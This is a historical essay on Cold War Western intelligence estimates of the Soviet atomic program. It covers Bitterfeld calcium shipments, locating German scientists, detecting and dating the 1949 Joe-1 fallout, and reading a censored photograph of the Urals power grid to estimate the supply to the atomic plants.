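By then the British had an agent inside the plant, who reported each month's shipments box by box. Lowenhaupt judged that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the Bitterfeld operation as the Russians did. They planned to sabotage it by adding a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well. The agent refused to add enough for the plan to work because he expected to be caught, and the first Soviet test then made the plan pointless.

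### Placing the factory at Elektrostal

The labels on the boxes did not reliably show where the calcium was going. The equipment bound for Zaporozhe turned out to be for making magnesium. Other reports mentioned Leningrad, Magnitogorsk, Kiev and Dzerzhinsk, and the official recipient kept changing its name. By 1950 the address was only a number, which a returned prisoner of war recognized as that of a labor battalion at a railroad transfer yard in Frankfurt an der Oder. The address on a shipping document, including one for AI chips today, may belong to a middleman.

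Better evidence pointed to Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow. The Soviet authorities had taken the German scientist Adolf Krebs there for a job interview with Riehl, who was already producing uranium in electric furnaces. Krebs declined the job, went home to East Germany and fled west. A former secretary of Riehl's told an agent that Riehl's latest letter was postmarked Elektrostal, 7 October 1946, instead of bearing the usual Moscow post office box. A search of the files then turned up an earlier British report of three carloads of uranium ore sent to the town from the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia.

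In mid-1947 an informant with access to Bitterfeld's records supplied a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July. Krebs's story and the postmark were consistent with a research laboratory, but a laboratory would not need ore and calcium by the carload. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues concluded that Elektrostal had a full-scale uranium metal factory. The evidence came from a traveler, a postmark and two sets of rail shipments, so one mistaken source could not have accounted for all of it.

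### Reading the German scientists' mail

Riehl's group was one of several. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* recounts how British and American intelligence tried to track them all. Riehl and six colleagues had left Germany by June 1945. Gustav Hertz, the Nobel laureate who had discovered the gaseous diffusion method, flew to Moscow soon afterward. By the end of the year, Soviet authorities had assembled well over a hundred German technicians for atomic work, grouped around a few good scientists.

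The scientists' letters home were more useful than attempts to recruit spies in East German institutes. Soviet censors cut most of the substance and gave every letter the same Moscow return address, but they let family news through. For example, several people mentioned the same small child's death from playing with matches, which helped analysts work out who was living together.

The censors also let the letter writers describe the weather. Hans Born, a specialist in the biological effects of radiation, had left Elektrostal with his group in 1948, and nobody in the West knew where they had gone. British analysts compared the weather in the group's letters with Soviet weather charts for the same days. After about a dozen comparisons, only the stretch of the Ural Mountains around Sverdlovsk fitted them all.

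One member of the group had also described his journey. He spent a day in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow, and traveled on to a large town. The next day he took a five-hour train ride and then a two-hour bus trip. Timetables ruled out most routes, and the best remaining match was a train from Sverdlovsk to Kyshtym. Scientists who later returned to Germany confirmed that the group had been near Kyshtym.

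The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb was also in the Kyshtym area. But the British analysts found Born's group only in 1951, two years after the test. Analysts similarly used train times and mentions of good river swimming to place Heinz Pose's reactor specialists near Obninsk, southwest of Moscow.

The Germans' specialties helped analysts work out which parts of the program existed but, as Steury notes, did not directly reveal how far any part had progressed. The scientists went home in 1954 and 1955, after several years in routine jobs, which the Soviets called "cooling off." British and American officers then questioned those willing to talk and got fuller answers. According to Burr (2018) in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, the CIA concluded from these interviews that the Germans had hastened Soviet production of uranium metal. In the 1940s its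 analysts had assumed that a shortage of good ore canceled out any such help.

### How much uranium?

The calcium also gave analysts a way to estimate the size of the program. In the fluoride process, each atom of uranium takes two atoms of calcium. Since a uranium-238 atom weighs about 238 units and a calcium atom about 40, the largest possible yield is

$$\frac{238}{2\times 40}\approx 3\text{ tons of uranium per ton of calcium}$$

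Real plants use extra calcium and lose some metal, so the analysts assumed a yield of a little over two tons of uranium per ton of calcium. Thirty tons of calcium a month would then produce about 60 tons of uranium. By mid-1949 they estimated the stockpile of distilled calcium at 680 tons, enough for about 1,500 tons of uranium.

They also had an estimate based on ore, which put the probable amount of uranium at 850 tons and the possible amount at 1,320. The calcium figure was 76 percent higher than the probable amount and 14 percent higher than the possible amount.

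Both methods gave upper limits, since uranium production needs both ore and calcium, and a factory could be stockpiling the calcium. The ore estimate was too unreliable to justify choosing the lower limit, because it relied on prewar geological surveys. Steury reports that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

The calcium order was itself evidence about Soviet ore supplies, because the people who placed it knew far more about Soviet mines than any American did and had little reason to order calcium for uranium they never expected to have. American analysts came close to seeing this in June 1947, when they calculated that the calcium was probably meant to supply two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But they thought known ore reserves could not support a project of that size, and concluded that the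 program "is not proceeding well". Lowenhaupt later called this hubris. Nobody had considered that the Soviet planners might know what they were doing and that the American ore figures might be too low.

By mid-1949 the analysts were considering two possibilities: a single 250-megawatt reactor, which was a compromise estimate, or a reactor that used heavy water. They learned in 1956 that the first Soviet production reactor had been rated at 100 megawatts, and that total capacity had reached perhaps 700 to 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. The original calcium estimate was therefore a better guide to the program's long-term size than the compromise. Lowenhaupt thought they had missed another clue in the German plans for a calcium chloride plant in the Soviet Union, which provided for "the possibility of being doubled".

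The low ore figures explain the underestimate of the program's size better than the error in the date. At the rates the analysts assumed, a 250-megawatt reactor would need about 100 tons of uranium to start and 250 tons a year to run. They expected each ton to yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so a year's supply would give 50 to 100 kilograms, compared with about 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Even the lower ore figure of 850 tons was more than enough for a first bomb.

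### How the forecast changed

American forecasts did not improve steadily as evidence accumulated. These are the main ones that Steury and Lowenhaupt describe:

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | none given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
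| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the last of these forecasts, and less than a year before the earliest date the analysts had given for a test. Steury observes that the forecasts had become more precise but less accurate.

Other forecasts were no better. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 both General Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, thought the Soviets were a decade away from a bomb. Some officials worried about the effect of such forecasts. Northrup and Rock, in their history of how the Air Force detected the test, quote an intelligence director who complained that the December 1947 estimate would lull its readers into a false sense of security.

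### The first reactor and the American timetable

The June 1947 forecast was based on a comparison with the American program. The analysts thought the Soviets had, at best, enough uranium for a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans first operated in December 1942. The first American bomb test followed about 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb.

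Analysts used an accurate interval from first reactor to bomb test but counted from the wrong date. The first Soviet reactor had begun operating on Christmas Day 1946, 32 months before the bomb test. Had analysts known about the reactor and added the American interval, they would have predicted a test in the summer of 1949.

Steury argues that American experience did not provide a valid timetable for the Soviet program. That criticism applies better to the most probable date than to the earliest one. The analysts treated the American pace as a limit the Soviets could reach only if everything went well, but the Soviets nearly matched it. The close match was partly luck, since Soviet engineers had poorer ore but could draw on stolen American designs.

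Evidence of the reactor's start had already reached Bitterfeld. In February 1947 the plant received new limits on impurities, which were more realistic than the theoretical ones of the previous November. Lowenhaupt later attributed the change to the reactor, which had given Soviet physicists practical experience. At the time he and his colleagues thought the physicists had only been taking measurements on a small mock-up. They therefore dated the first reactor to the second half of 1947 and moved their earliest date for a bomb later as well.

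### Heavy water and graphite

The analysts were also unsure what kind of reactor would make the plutonium. In comments on the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), the last interagency estimate before the test, a State Department official wrote that there was now definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program. With heavy water alone, the Soviets could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. There were "not even low grade rumors" of the Soviets making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor, but the official did not rule out a graphite reactor.

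The heavy-water plants were real, but the first bomb's plutonium came from a graphite reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that the project had chosen graphite because it would be quicker. The absence of rumors about graphite was weak evidence against its use, since Western intelligence had very few sources inside the Soviet Union.

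The Bitterfeld specifications offered a better clue, because a heavy-water reactor can tolerate many more impurities in its uranium than a graphite reactor. The Soviets were specifying a purity that only a graphite reactor required. Lowenhaupt found it odd in retrospect that nobody had inferred a graphite reactor from this. He supposed that the analysts had American practice in mind, since the United States used equally pure uranium in both types.

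### Why 1953 seemed more likely

The analysts put the most probable date three years after the earliest one because they expected the Soviets to run into trouble. Steury stresses their confidence that ore was scarce and that Western export controls were depriving Soviet laboratories of equipment. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, also mentioned some direct evidence of trouble, a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The report may well have been true, but progress that seemed slow to Stalin was compatible with a bomb two years later.

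The analysts also did not know how much the Soviets had learned from spies. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which was responsible for the government's overall judgment, believed until at least 1950 that espionage inside the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets. Burr notes that it saved them a year or two. They had also learned much from the official American history of the project, published in 1945, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. An observer who assumed that they had to repeat all the American research would have expected delays.

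### What the CIA did with the reports

Burr writes that ORE failed to consider the calcium intelligence, and Steury finds it incredible that the office paid so little attention to it. ORE produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to atomic energy. Its analysts were busy with Soviet intentions, the Berlin blockade and a possible Communist election victory in Italy. Steury also suggests that the nuclear specialists, mostly scientists, may have been uncomfortable with information from secret agents.

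Neglect is only part of the explanation. The June 1947 report discussed the calcium at length, and Lowenhaupt recalls that he and his colleagues added their Bitterfeld figures to the interagency estimates of 1948 and 1949 as soon as they compiled them. Lowenhaupt was defending his own section's work, but the 1947 report supports him on this point. The analysts who knew the calcium evidence best used it, but gave it too little weight when it conflicted with the ore estimates. Within a week of Truman's announcement of the Soviet test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, similarly blamed forecasts that had relied entirely on geological reasoning.

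In October 1949 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible for a Soviet bomb. A senator then read out the date it had called most probable, mid-1953. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had repeated that date in a paper of 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test.

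## Fallout from the first Soviet atomic test, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which American intelligence named Joe-1 after Stalin, on 29 August 1949. The United States learned of the test from a detection network that had run routinely for only about five months. Some of the country's best physicists had doubted that such a network could work.

### Setting up the network

In September 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who headed the CIA's predecessor, asked Groves what instruments might detect a foreign atomic test. According to Northrup and Rock, who both worked on the detection program, Groves replied in late December that suitable instruments were feasible but still needed development. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a Wall Street banker, joined the Atomic Energy Commission. Within a week he asked what the military was doing to detect a Soviet test and learned that it was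 doing nothing. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, found this hard to believe and said "Hell! We must be doing it!", according to *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* in Invention & Technology.

That June, Hillenkoetter estimated that a working system would take two years. The commission's chairman called this unacceptable, but the estimate proved about right. On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. They became the independent US Air Force two days later and soon set up a secret office, AFOAT-1, to run what became the Atomic Energy Detection System. Eisenhower's order provided no money. AFOAT-1 asked for $30 million for its first full year, and defense research officials cut the program to $12 million and then to $6 million.

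Oppenheimer was among those who doubted that anyone could collect debris from a bomb exploded high in the air. He expected the particles to be too few and too small. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques calculated that the vaporized bomb would condense into particles large enough for a filter to catch. Henriques was chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company that made radiation instruments.

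The Air Force tested this a few weeks later during Operation Sandstone, a series of three American bomb tests at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific. Its teams tried almost every method anyone had suggested, including pointing telescopes at the moon to look for a reflected flash. The US Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) and the historian Michael Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*, give these results for the main methods:

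| Method | Greatest range in the trials | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seismographs | about 500 miles | could not reliably tell a bomb from an earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | about 600 miles | little debris reaches the ground farther away |
| Acoustic sensors | 1,000 to 1,700 miles | nobody knew how reliable they were |
| Filters on aircraft | thousands of miles | the aircraft has to fly through the debris |

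Besides their greater range, filters collected material that chemists could analyze, whereas radiation counters showed only that radioactivity had risen. The Air Force concluded that only this analysis could prove that an explosion had been atomic.

By April 1949 converted B-29 bombers were flying regularly from Alaska to Japan and to the North Pole, carrying 9-by-22-inch paper filters. Every three hours the crews depressurized the plane and changed the filters, without having been told what they were for.

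The Navy ran its own, cheaper program, Project Rain Barrel. Friedman and colleagues, who took part, write that the Naval Research Laboratory had sent radiation counters to dozens of sites. Early in 1948 its physicists noticed that a counter on their own roof gave higher readings when it rained, because rain washes radioactive dust out of the air. To concentrate the dust, they borrowed a method from the Washington waterworks, adding aluminum sulfate so that fine particles clumped and sank. They reduced 2,500 gallons of cistern water from the Virgin Islands to five gallons of sludge, which contained fission products from the American Sandstone tests.

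By April 1949 the Navy had rain collectors in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, each with a 1,000-square-foot aluminum roof that drained into a tank. It had asked for $80,000 to build a network of them, while the Air Force wanted $32 million for its filter flights. Air Force critics objected that the method depended on rain falling at the right place and time, though Friedman and colleagues say rain always fell where and when they needed it.

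### From the filter to the announcement

The Soviet bomb exploded at seven in the morning at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Winds carried its debris east over Asia and the Pacific. On Saturday 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska passed through some of it at 18,000 feet. A Geiger counter reading of 50 counts per minute was enough to raise an alert. After the plane landed, one of its filters gave a reading of 85 and another gave 153.

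The news reached AFOAT-1's data center in Washington that evening. A classified chart from Friday's briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. The 153-count filter would take three days to reach Tracerlab's new laboratory in Berkeley, so the Alaskan station kept measuring how fast a second filter was losing its radioactivity. Most natural radioactivity in the air comes from radon, whose products largely decay within hours, while a mixture of fission products a few days old fades much more slowly. With each reading, the staff became more convinced that they were seeing fresh fission products.

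They could not tell whether the plane had met the front or the end of a radioactive cloud, so they sent more flights across its likely path. On Monday a plane from Guam collected a sample that measured about 1,000 counts per minute. By 16 September the Air Force had flown 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

Tracerlab telephoned at 3:30 a.m. on 7 September to report barium and cerium, and called again before nine to report molybdenum. The next day William Webster, the defense official responsible for atomic energy, decided the source might well be a Soviet bomb.

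By 10 September the cloud was over the Atlantic, and American officials told the British that it would soon pass north of Scotland. Britain also flew filters, but its next routine flight was not due until 14 September, and Burr notes that the British could have missed important evidence without the warning. On the extra flights, they caught about 20 times as much radioactivity as they had from any of the Sandstone tests. The Navy's counters at Kodiak gave strong signals whenever it rained between 6 and 17 September. In Washington, the Navy's air monitor responded on the 10th, and its chemists sampled the next rain on the 13th.

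Meanwhile, the Defense Department nearly stopped funding the network. An advisory panel appointed that spring had recommended cutting the year's budget to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed. By 16 September its superiors had agreed and ordered an end to further spending. They reversed the order after learning that the network had just detected fallout from the Soviet test.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, led a group of experts, including Oppenheimer, that reviewed the evidence. On 20 September the group endorsed AFOAT-1's finding that the debris came from a bomb. Truman received confirmation the next day, according to Lynch's *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia’s First Nuclear Test* (2019).

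Officials met on 23 September to settle the wording and timing of an announcement, and some wanted to wait a few days for a fuller analysis. Then a caller warned that a rumor of the test had reached the news wires, and the White House released the announcement immediately. *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) mentioned only "an atomic explosion" within recent weeks. It did not say where in the Soviet Union the explosion had happened or how the Americans knew.

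### One real alert in 112

The 3 September filter set off alert number 112. The first 111 had natural causes, such as volcanoes and ordinary changes in background radiation. Northrup and Rock also mention that some of the B-29s had been contaminated at Eniwetok, so they came back radioactive even after flying through clean air.

AFOAT-1 had lowered the threshold for aircraft filters from 100 counts per minute to 50 on 1 August, four weeks before the Soviet test. Under the old rule, the filter with 85 counts would not have raised an alert. But another filter from the same plane, with 153 counts, exceeded both thresholds, as did many of the later samples. The change would have mattered more if the bomb had been smaller or the plane had only grazed the cloud.

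A low threshold produces more false positives. AFOAT-1 could tolerate them because checking an alert took only a few flights and some laboratory work, and Tracerlab improved its methods with each alert. An alert alone was very weak evidence, since on the network's record the odds that it came from a bomb were about 1 to 111. To raise those odds to 9 to 1, the follow-up tests needed a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Chemical analysis could provide a ratio that high because volcanoes and earthquakes do not make barium-140 or molybdenum-99 in detectable amounts.

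Hillenkoetter's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), a memorandum the CIA director dated 9 September, listed four possible sources of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American reactors at Hanford, and an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. It noted that a volcano in northern Japan had been active on 2 September. Tracerlab had identified fission products two days before the memorandum, which should have ruled out the volcano. The plant accident was harder to exclude, since a reactor makes the same fission products as a bomb. To tell the two apart, chemists had to find out when the fission had happened.

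### Dating the explosion

Each radioactive isotope has a fixed half-life, the time in which half of its atoms decay. The half-life is 12.75 days for barium-140 and 32.5 days for cerium-141. Fission produces both, and the barium decays faster, so the ratio of barium activity to cerium activity falls at a known rate. The ratio doesn't depend on how much of the cloud a filter catches, provided it catches both elements equally well.

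Let R₀ be the ratio of the two activities just after the explosion, R the ratio when a chemist measures it, and t the time in between. Each decay constant λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life, which gives 0.0544 per day for barium and 0.0213 for cerium. Then

$$R=R_0\,e^{-(\lambda_{Ba}-\lambda_{Ce})t}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad t=\frac{\ln(R_0/R)}{\lambda_{Ba}-\lambda_{Ce}}$$

The decay constants differ by about 0.033 per day, so the ratio halves every 21 days. Fission produces nearly equal numbers of the two kinds of atom, and activity is the number of atoms multiplied by the decay constant, so R₀ is about 0.0544/0.0213, or 2.55. If a chemist had measured a ratio of 1.9 on 7 September, the time since the explosion would be ln(2.55/1.9)/0.033, or about 8.9 days, which gives a test date of 29 August.

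A 5 percent error in the measured ratio would move that date by a day and a half. Barium-140 can also be undercounted because it forms from xenon-140, which remains a gas for several seconds while other elements condense into particles. A filter can therefore catch too little barium, which makes the explosion seem older than it is. American chemists had seen this problem in their own tests.

Tracerlab reduced these errors by dating several fission products separately and comparing what its chemists called their "radioactive birthdays". Molybdenum-99 was especially useful because its half-life is only 66 hours. Its ratio to cerium-141 halves about every three days, so a 5 percent error in the ratio moves the date by only about five hours.

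The comparison also helped rule out a reactor accident. A bomb makes all its fission products at nearly the same time, within about a millionth of a second. A reactor makes them continuously, and the short-lived ones decay while the long-lived ones build up. If debris had just escaped from a reactor that had been running for a year, the formula would give two ages that could not both come from a single explosion, about 28 days from barium and cerium but only about 11 days from molybdenum and cerium.

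The laboratories' dates differed mainly in precision. Los Alamos thought the debris was probably no more than a month old, and the Navy thought the fission had probably occurred no earlier than 24 August. AFOAT-1 gave a range from 27 to 30 August. Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab dated the explosion to 00:00 Greenwich time on 29 August, one hour before it actually occurred. Such accuracy must have been partly luck, because even with molybdenum it would require measuring the ratio to within about 1 percent. The government doesn't seem to have relied on Tracerlab's date. According to Gordin, officials believed until the mid-1950s that the test had taken place on 27 August.

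### Working out the design

Before Truman announced the test, AFOAT-1 concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper. A tamper is a heavy shell around the core that holds the core together slightly longer and reflects neutrons back into it, so more of the plutonium splits.

The tamper also left a trace in the debris. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it soon turns into neptunium-239, so the neptunium in the debris showed that neutrons had struck a good deal of uranium-238. After more tests with material that Los Alamos irradiated for the purpose, Tracerlab concluded that the bomb had contained ordinary, unenriched uranium. Ordinary uranium cannot explode on its own, so the core had to be made of something else.

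The mix of fission products pointed to plutonium. Plutonium-239 yields roughly ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 does, for example. The rainwater at Kodiak provided more direct evidence. Navy chemists separated a sample from it that gave off about ten alpha particles a minute. Alpha particles from different elements travel different distances because their energies differ, and the tracks these particles left in a stack of photographic emulsion were the right length for plutonium. A chemist at the University of California later found that the proportions of plutonium isotopes in the sample fitted an explosion and not a reactor accident. In 1964, debris from China's first bomb showed that American analysts had been wrong about its core.

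Invention & Technology argues that the bomb's resemblance to the one dropped on Nagasaki revealed massive Soviet espionage. The Soviets had copied the American design, but the debris was weak evidence of copying. The debris showed which materials were in the bomb, and a competent team working alone might have chosen the same ones. For other reasons, British investigators were already looking into Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had passed on details of the design.

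Debris can also show how efficiently a bomb worked. If a sample contains the products of f fissions and p unsplit plutonium atoms, the share of the plutonium that split is roughly f/(f + p), regardless of how much of the cloud was sampled. To calculate the explosive yield from this share, analysts also need to know how much plutonium the bomb contained, which the sample does not show. For Joe-1, they instead estimated the total amount of debris from the weather and the samples, and got a yield of about 20 kilotons, the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT.

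### Tracing the cloud back

To find the test site, meteorologists worked backward from the places where aircraft had met the cloud. They needed the wind at each point along the way, but the Soviet Union did not share its weather data, so for much of the route they used the geostrophic wind, a theoretical value calculated from air pressure and the rotation of the earth. Gordin writes that this value could be wrong by 25 percent in either direction. Over a track of 4,000 miles, that is an error of 1,000 miles.

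The result was a set of maps, colored in crayon to show how probable each area was. The possible area stretched from 35 to 170 degrees east, from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka. The maps were enough to place the explosion in Soviet territory but not to identify a test site. The errors in date and place were also linked, because assuming an earlier explosion gives the cloud more time to travel and so moves its estimated starting point.

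Acoustic records eventually gave a much better estimate of where and when the test took place. In September analysts searched the records of the Army's acoustic stations and the government's seismographs and found nothing. When they later rechecked the acoustic records, they found weak signals at two stations. Burr reports that these apparently fixed the location to within 100 miles and the time to within 10 minutes. The acoustic network had not raised an alarm when it recorded the explosion, and its signals became useful only after analysts had learned from the fallout that a test had taken place, and roughly when.

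### What fallout could not show

Fallout monitoring could not give advance warning of the Soviet bomb because there was no fallout to detect until the test. By then the Soviets had been running a plutonium reactor near Kyshtym for more than a year and had extracted enough plutonium for a bomb, and none of the network's alerts had revealed this. The announcement came 25 days after the test, which was fast but did not make up for the mistaken forecasts.

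The debris also could not show whether this was the first Soviet test. In July 1948 a Navy chemist had sampled pond water in the Aleutians and at Kodiak and found no fission products, and the Kodiak rain collector had found none between April and August 1949. Friedman and colleagues took the pond samples as proof that the Soviets had not exploded a bomb in the air for several years. Samples from two Alaskan locations do not quite prove that, since debris from a small test could have passed elsewhere, but the negative results did make an earlier test less likely.

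The size of the Soviet stockpile was a larger unknown. After Truman's announcement, Soviet officials did not admit to a test and tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947. Fallout evidence could not disprove this, because a country can build bombs without exploding any. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return. According to Burr, the Soviet Union still had very few usable bombs at the end of 1951 and began large-scale production only in 1953.

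## Estimating the power supply of the Urals atomic plants, 1958–1959

Fallout had shown that the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb, but not how many bombs it was building. That number depended mostly on how much plutonium and enriched uranium its plants produced. By the late 1950s the CIA was trying to estimate this production from the plants' electricity use, and a censored magazine photograph helped it estimate one plant's power supply with surprising accuracy.

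Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston for Boston Edison, found a picture in the July 1958 issue of the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the office in Sverdlovsk where dispatchers ran the Urals power network. He took it to Henry Lowenhaupt, the analyst who had worked on the Bitterfeld calcium. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt recalls that the board on the office wall looked like a diagram of the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

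### Why electricity mattered

In a gaseous diffusion plant, the compressors that push the uranium gas through the barriers run day and night and use most of the electricity. With the same type of equipment, a plant that produces twice as much enriched uranium needs about twice the power. The American research institute IEER (2005) notes that the United States put its wartime diffusion plant in Tennessee partly because the coal and hydroelectric stations there could supply enough power.

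Electricity use is a less direct guide to plutonium output. A production reactor generates its own heat and uses electricity largely to pump cooling water, so its consumption depends on the cooling system as well as on how much plutonium it makes.

The CIA wanted to know the power supply of three sites in the Urals. Kyshtym made plutonium, and Verkh Neyvinsk, north of Sverdlovsk, had a gaseous diffusion plant. The third was a closed atomic site farther north, near Nizhnyaya Tura, and nobody in the agency knew its purpose.

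In *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Oleg Bukharin, a physicist who studies the Russian nuclear industry, describes elaborate Soviet efforts to hide the atomic program. As part of these efforts, the Soviet authorities classified information about electric power in the Urals, censored articles on it and kept foreigners out of most of the region. Reeves had only two serious accounts of the whole network, both intelligence reports written for the German general staff in 1944.

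### Reading the dispatchers' board

Reeves doubted at first that anyone could read the board. He had never seen a Soviet dispatching office, and he knew of nobody in America or Britain who understood the symbols. He could not tell how much of the Urals the board covered or which way was north. The dots on the substations might represent transformers, in which case counting them would give a good estimate of the power passing through. If they represented switches, he would have to calculate the power from the transmission lines and the stations feeding them.

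Reeves made his first identification from a long panel in the lower left corner. A meter in front of it hid the number of generators, but he recognized the pattern of line connections from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. The panel represented the Kama Hydroelectric Station near Perm, which needed a long panel because it had 24 small generators.

According to Soviet publications, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation called South, which served Sverdlovsk. Another line ran to South from a power station near Chelyabinsk, through two other known points. Reeves followed these connections across the board and identified four more panels. He could now see that the diagram had north to the left and east at the top.

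The number of generators provided a check on how Reeves had matched panels to stations. British power engineers who visited the region in 1957 had seen eight generators at the South Urals station and five at the Mid-Urals station. The panels Reeves had assigned to those stations had eight and five generator symbols. A mistaken reading could have matched one of these numbers by chance, but was less likely to match both. Later, a book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals mentioned generator number nine at Nizhnyaya Tura, and the panel Reeves had tentatively assigned to that station had nine dots.

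Reeves needed three months to be sure of the details in the picture and another two to work out what they implied. He later recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Lowenhaupt thought the real total might be higher, because Reeves probably remembered only the more important items. The picture showed how the network fitted together but would have been almost useless without the other material.

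Reeves also assumed that a plan to expand the Urals power supply, reported in a Soviet journal in 1948, was mainly meant to supply atomic plants. This turned out to be right and helped his estimate. If most of the new power had been for ordinary industry, the assumption could have led him to overestimate the supply to the atomic sites.

### Measuring the lines

The Soviet press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, more than 100 miles to the south. In the photograph, only one line reached South Substation from the north, and the magazine had cropped out the northern ends. The anniversary book gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the uranium plant. He then compared other distances with press reports of the miles of line built each quarter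 or year, and could account for all of them. Two lines ran to Verkh Neyvinsk from the north, and only one continued to Sverdlovsk.

Reeves did not know the location of South Substation to within 20 miles, and he had to consider that "South" might be a cover name for the substation feeding the uranium plant. He ruled this out using photographs from American camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union. One showed the lines from Kama passing west of Sverdlovsk much farther south than he had expected. South Substation was therefore south of the city, while the uranium plant was to the north. This location was also consistent with the published length of the line from the substation to the town of Kamensk, which was 85 miles.

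In another balloon photograph, Reeves judged from the width of the cut through the trees that two smaller, 110-kilovolt lines probably ran along it. A balloon recovered from the water in Iceland had photographed the route south from Nizhnyaya Tura, where the big lines bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed only to supply the two northern atomic sites. He also found a less cropped copy of the *Ogonyok* picture, and inferred from the extra strip at the top that there was a large substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

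Once Reeves had established the connections, he could estimate the flow of power, because power entering a point on a network must either leave it or be used there. A later study, the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), put the capacity of the Nizhnyaya Tura station at about 550 megawatts. If the station ran at full power and the atomic site beside it used 100 megawatts, about 450 would be left to send south to Verkh Neyvinsk. The uranium plant there also drew on other stations, and Reeves counted ten lines supplying it in all, three of 220 kilovolts and seven of 110.

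### The estimates and the U-2 flight

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods* gives Oak Ridge's consumption as roughly 2,000 megawatts, about twice as much. Reeves estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, for the reactor site at Kyshtym, and up to 100 megawatts for the unidentified site near Nizhnyaya Tura.

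A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura that July. Analysts judged from the equipment in the pictures that the figure for the uranium plant was only about 10 percent too high, which implies a true supply of around 910 megawatts. They also confirmed that the dots nearest the transmission lines were switches, so Reeves had been right not to count them as transformers. This check was also an estimate from photographs, but it used much more direct evidence.

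Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the flight did not test the second figure. The site near Nizhnyaya Tura turned out to be where the Soviets made and stored nuclear weapons. Reeves had correctly worked out the layout of its substations, but he could not have inferred what the site was for from a supply of up to 100 megawatts.

### Estimating by subtraction

Another CIA group, the economists of the Electric Power Branch, was approaching the problem from the opposite direction. They tried to estimate how much electricity a region generated, subtract what its ordinary industry used, and attribute the rest to atomic plants. Because most factories' demand rises and falls, they estimated the energy used over a period, in kilowatt-hours, whereas Reeves estimated power at a given time, in megawatts. Senior officials doubted that the two methods, even together, would produce reliable figures.

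The difficulty with subtraction is that a small percentage error in a large total can be a large error in the remainder. The National Photographic Interpretation Center put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 megawatts. Suppose, for illustration, that all of it was in use and that ordinary customers took 5,250. The remaining 1,250 megawatts equals the sum of Reeves's three figures, counting the northern site at its maximum. If the error was 5 percent in the total and 10 percent in ordinary consumption, and the errors were independent, the error in the remainder would be

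$$\sqrt{(0.05\times 6{,}500)^2+(0.10\times 5{,}250)^2}\approx 620\text{ megawatts}$$

That is half of the amount the economists wanted to measure.

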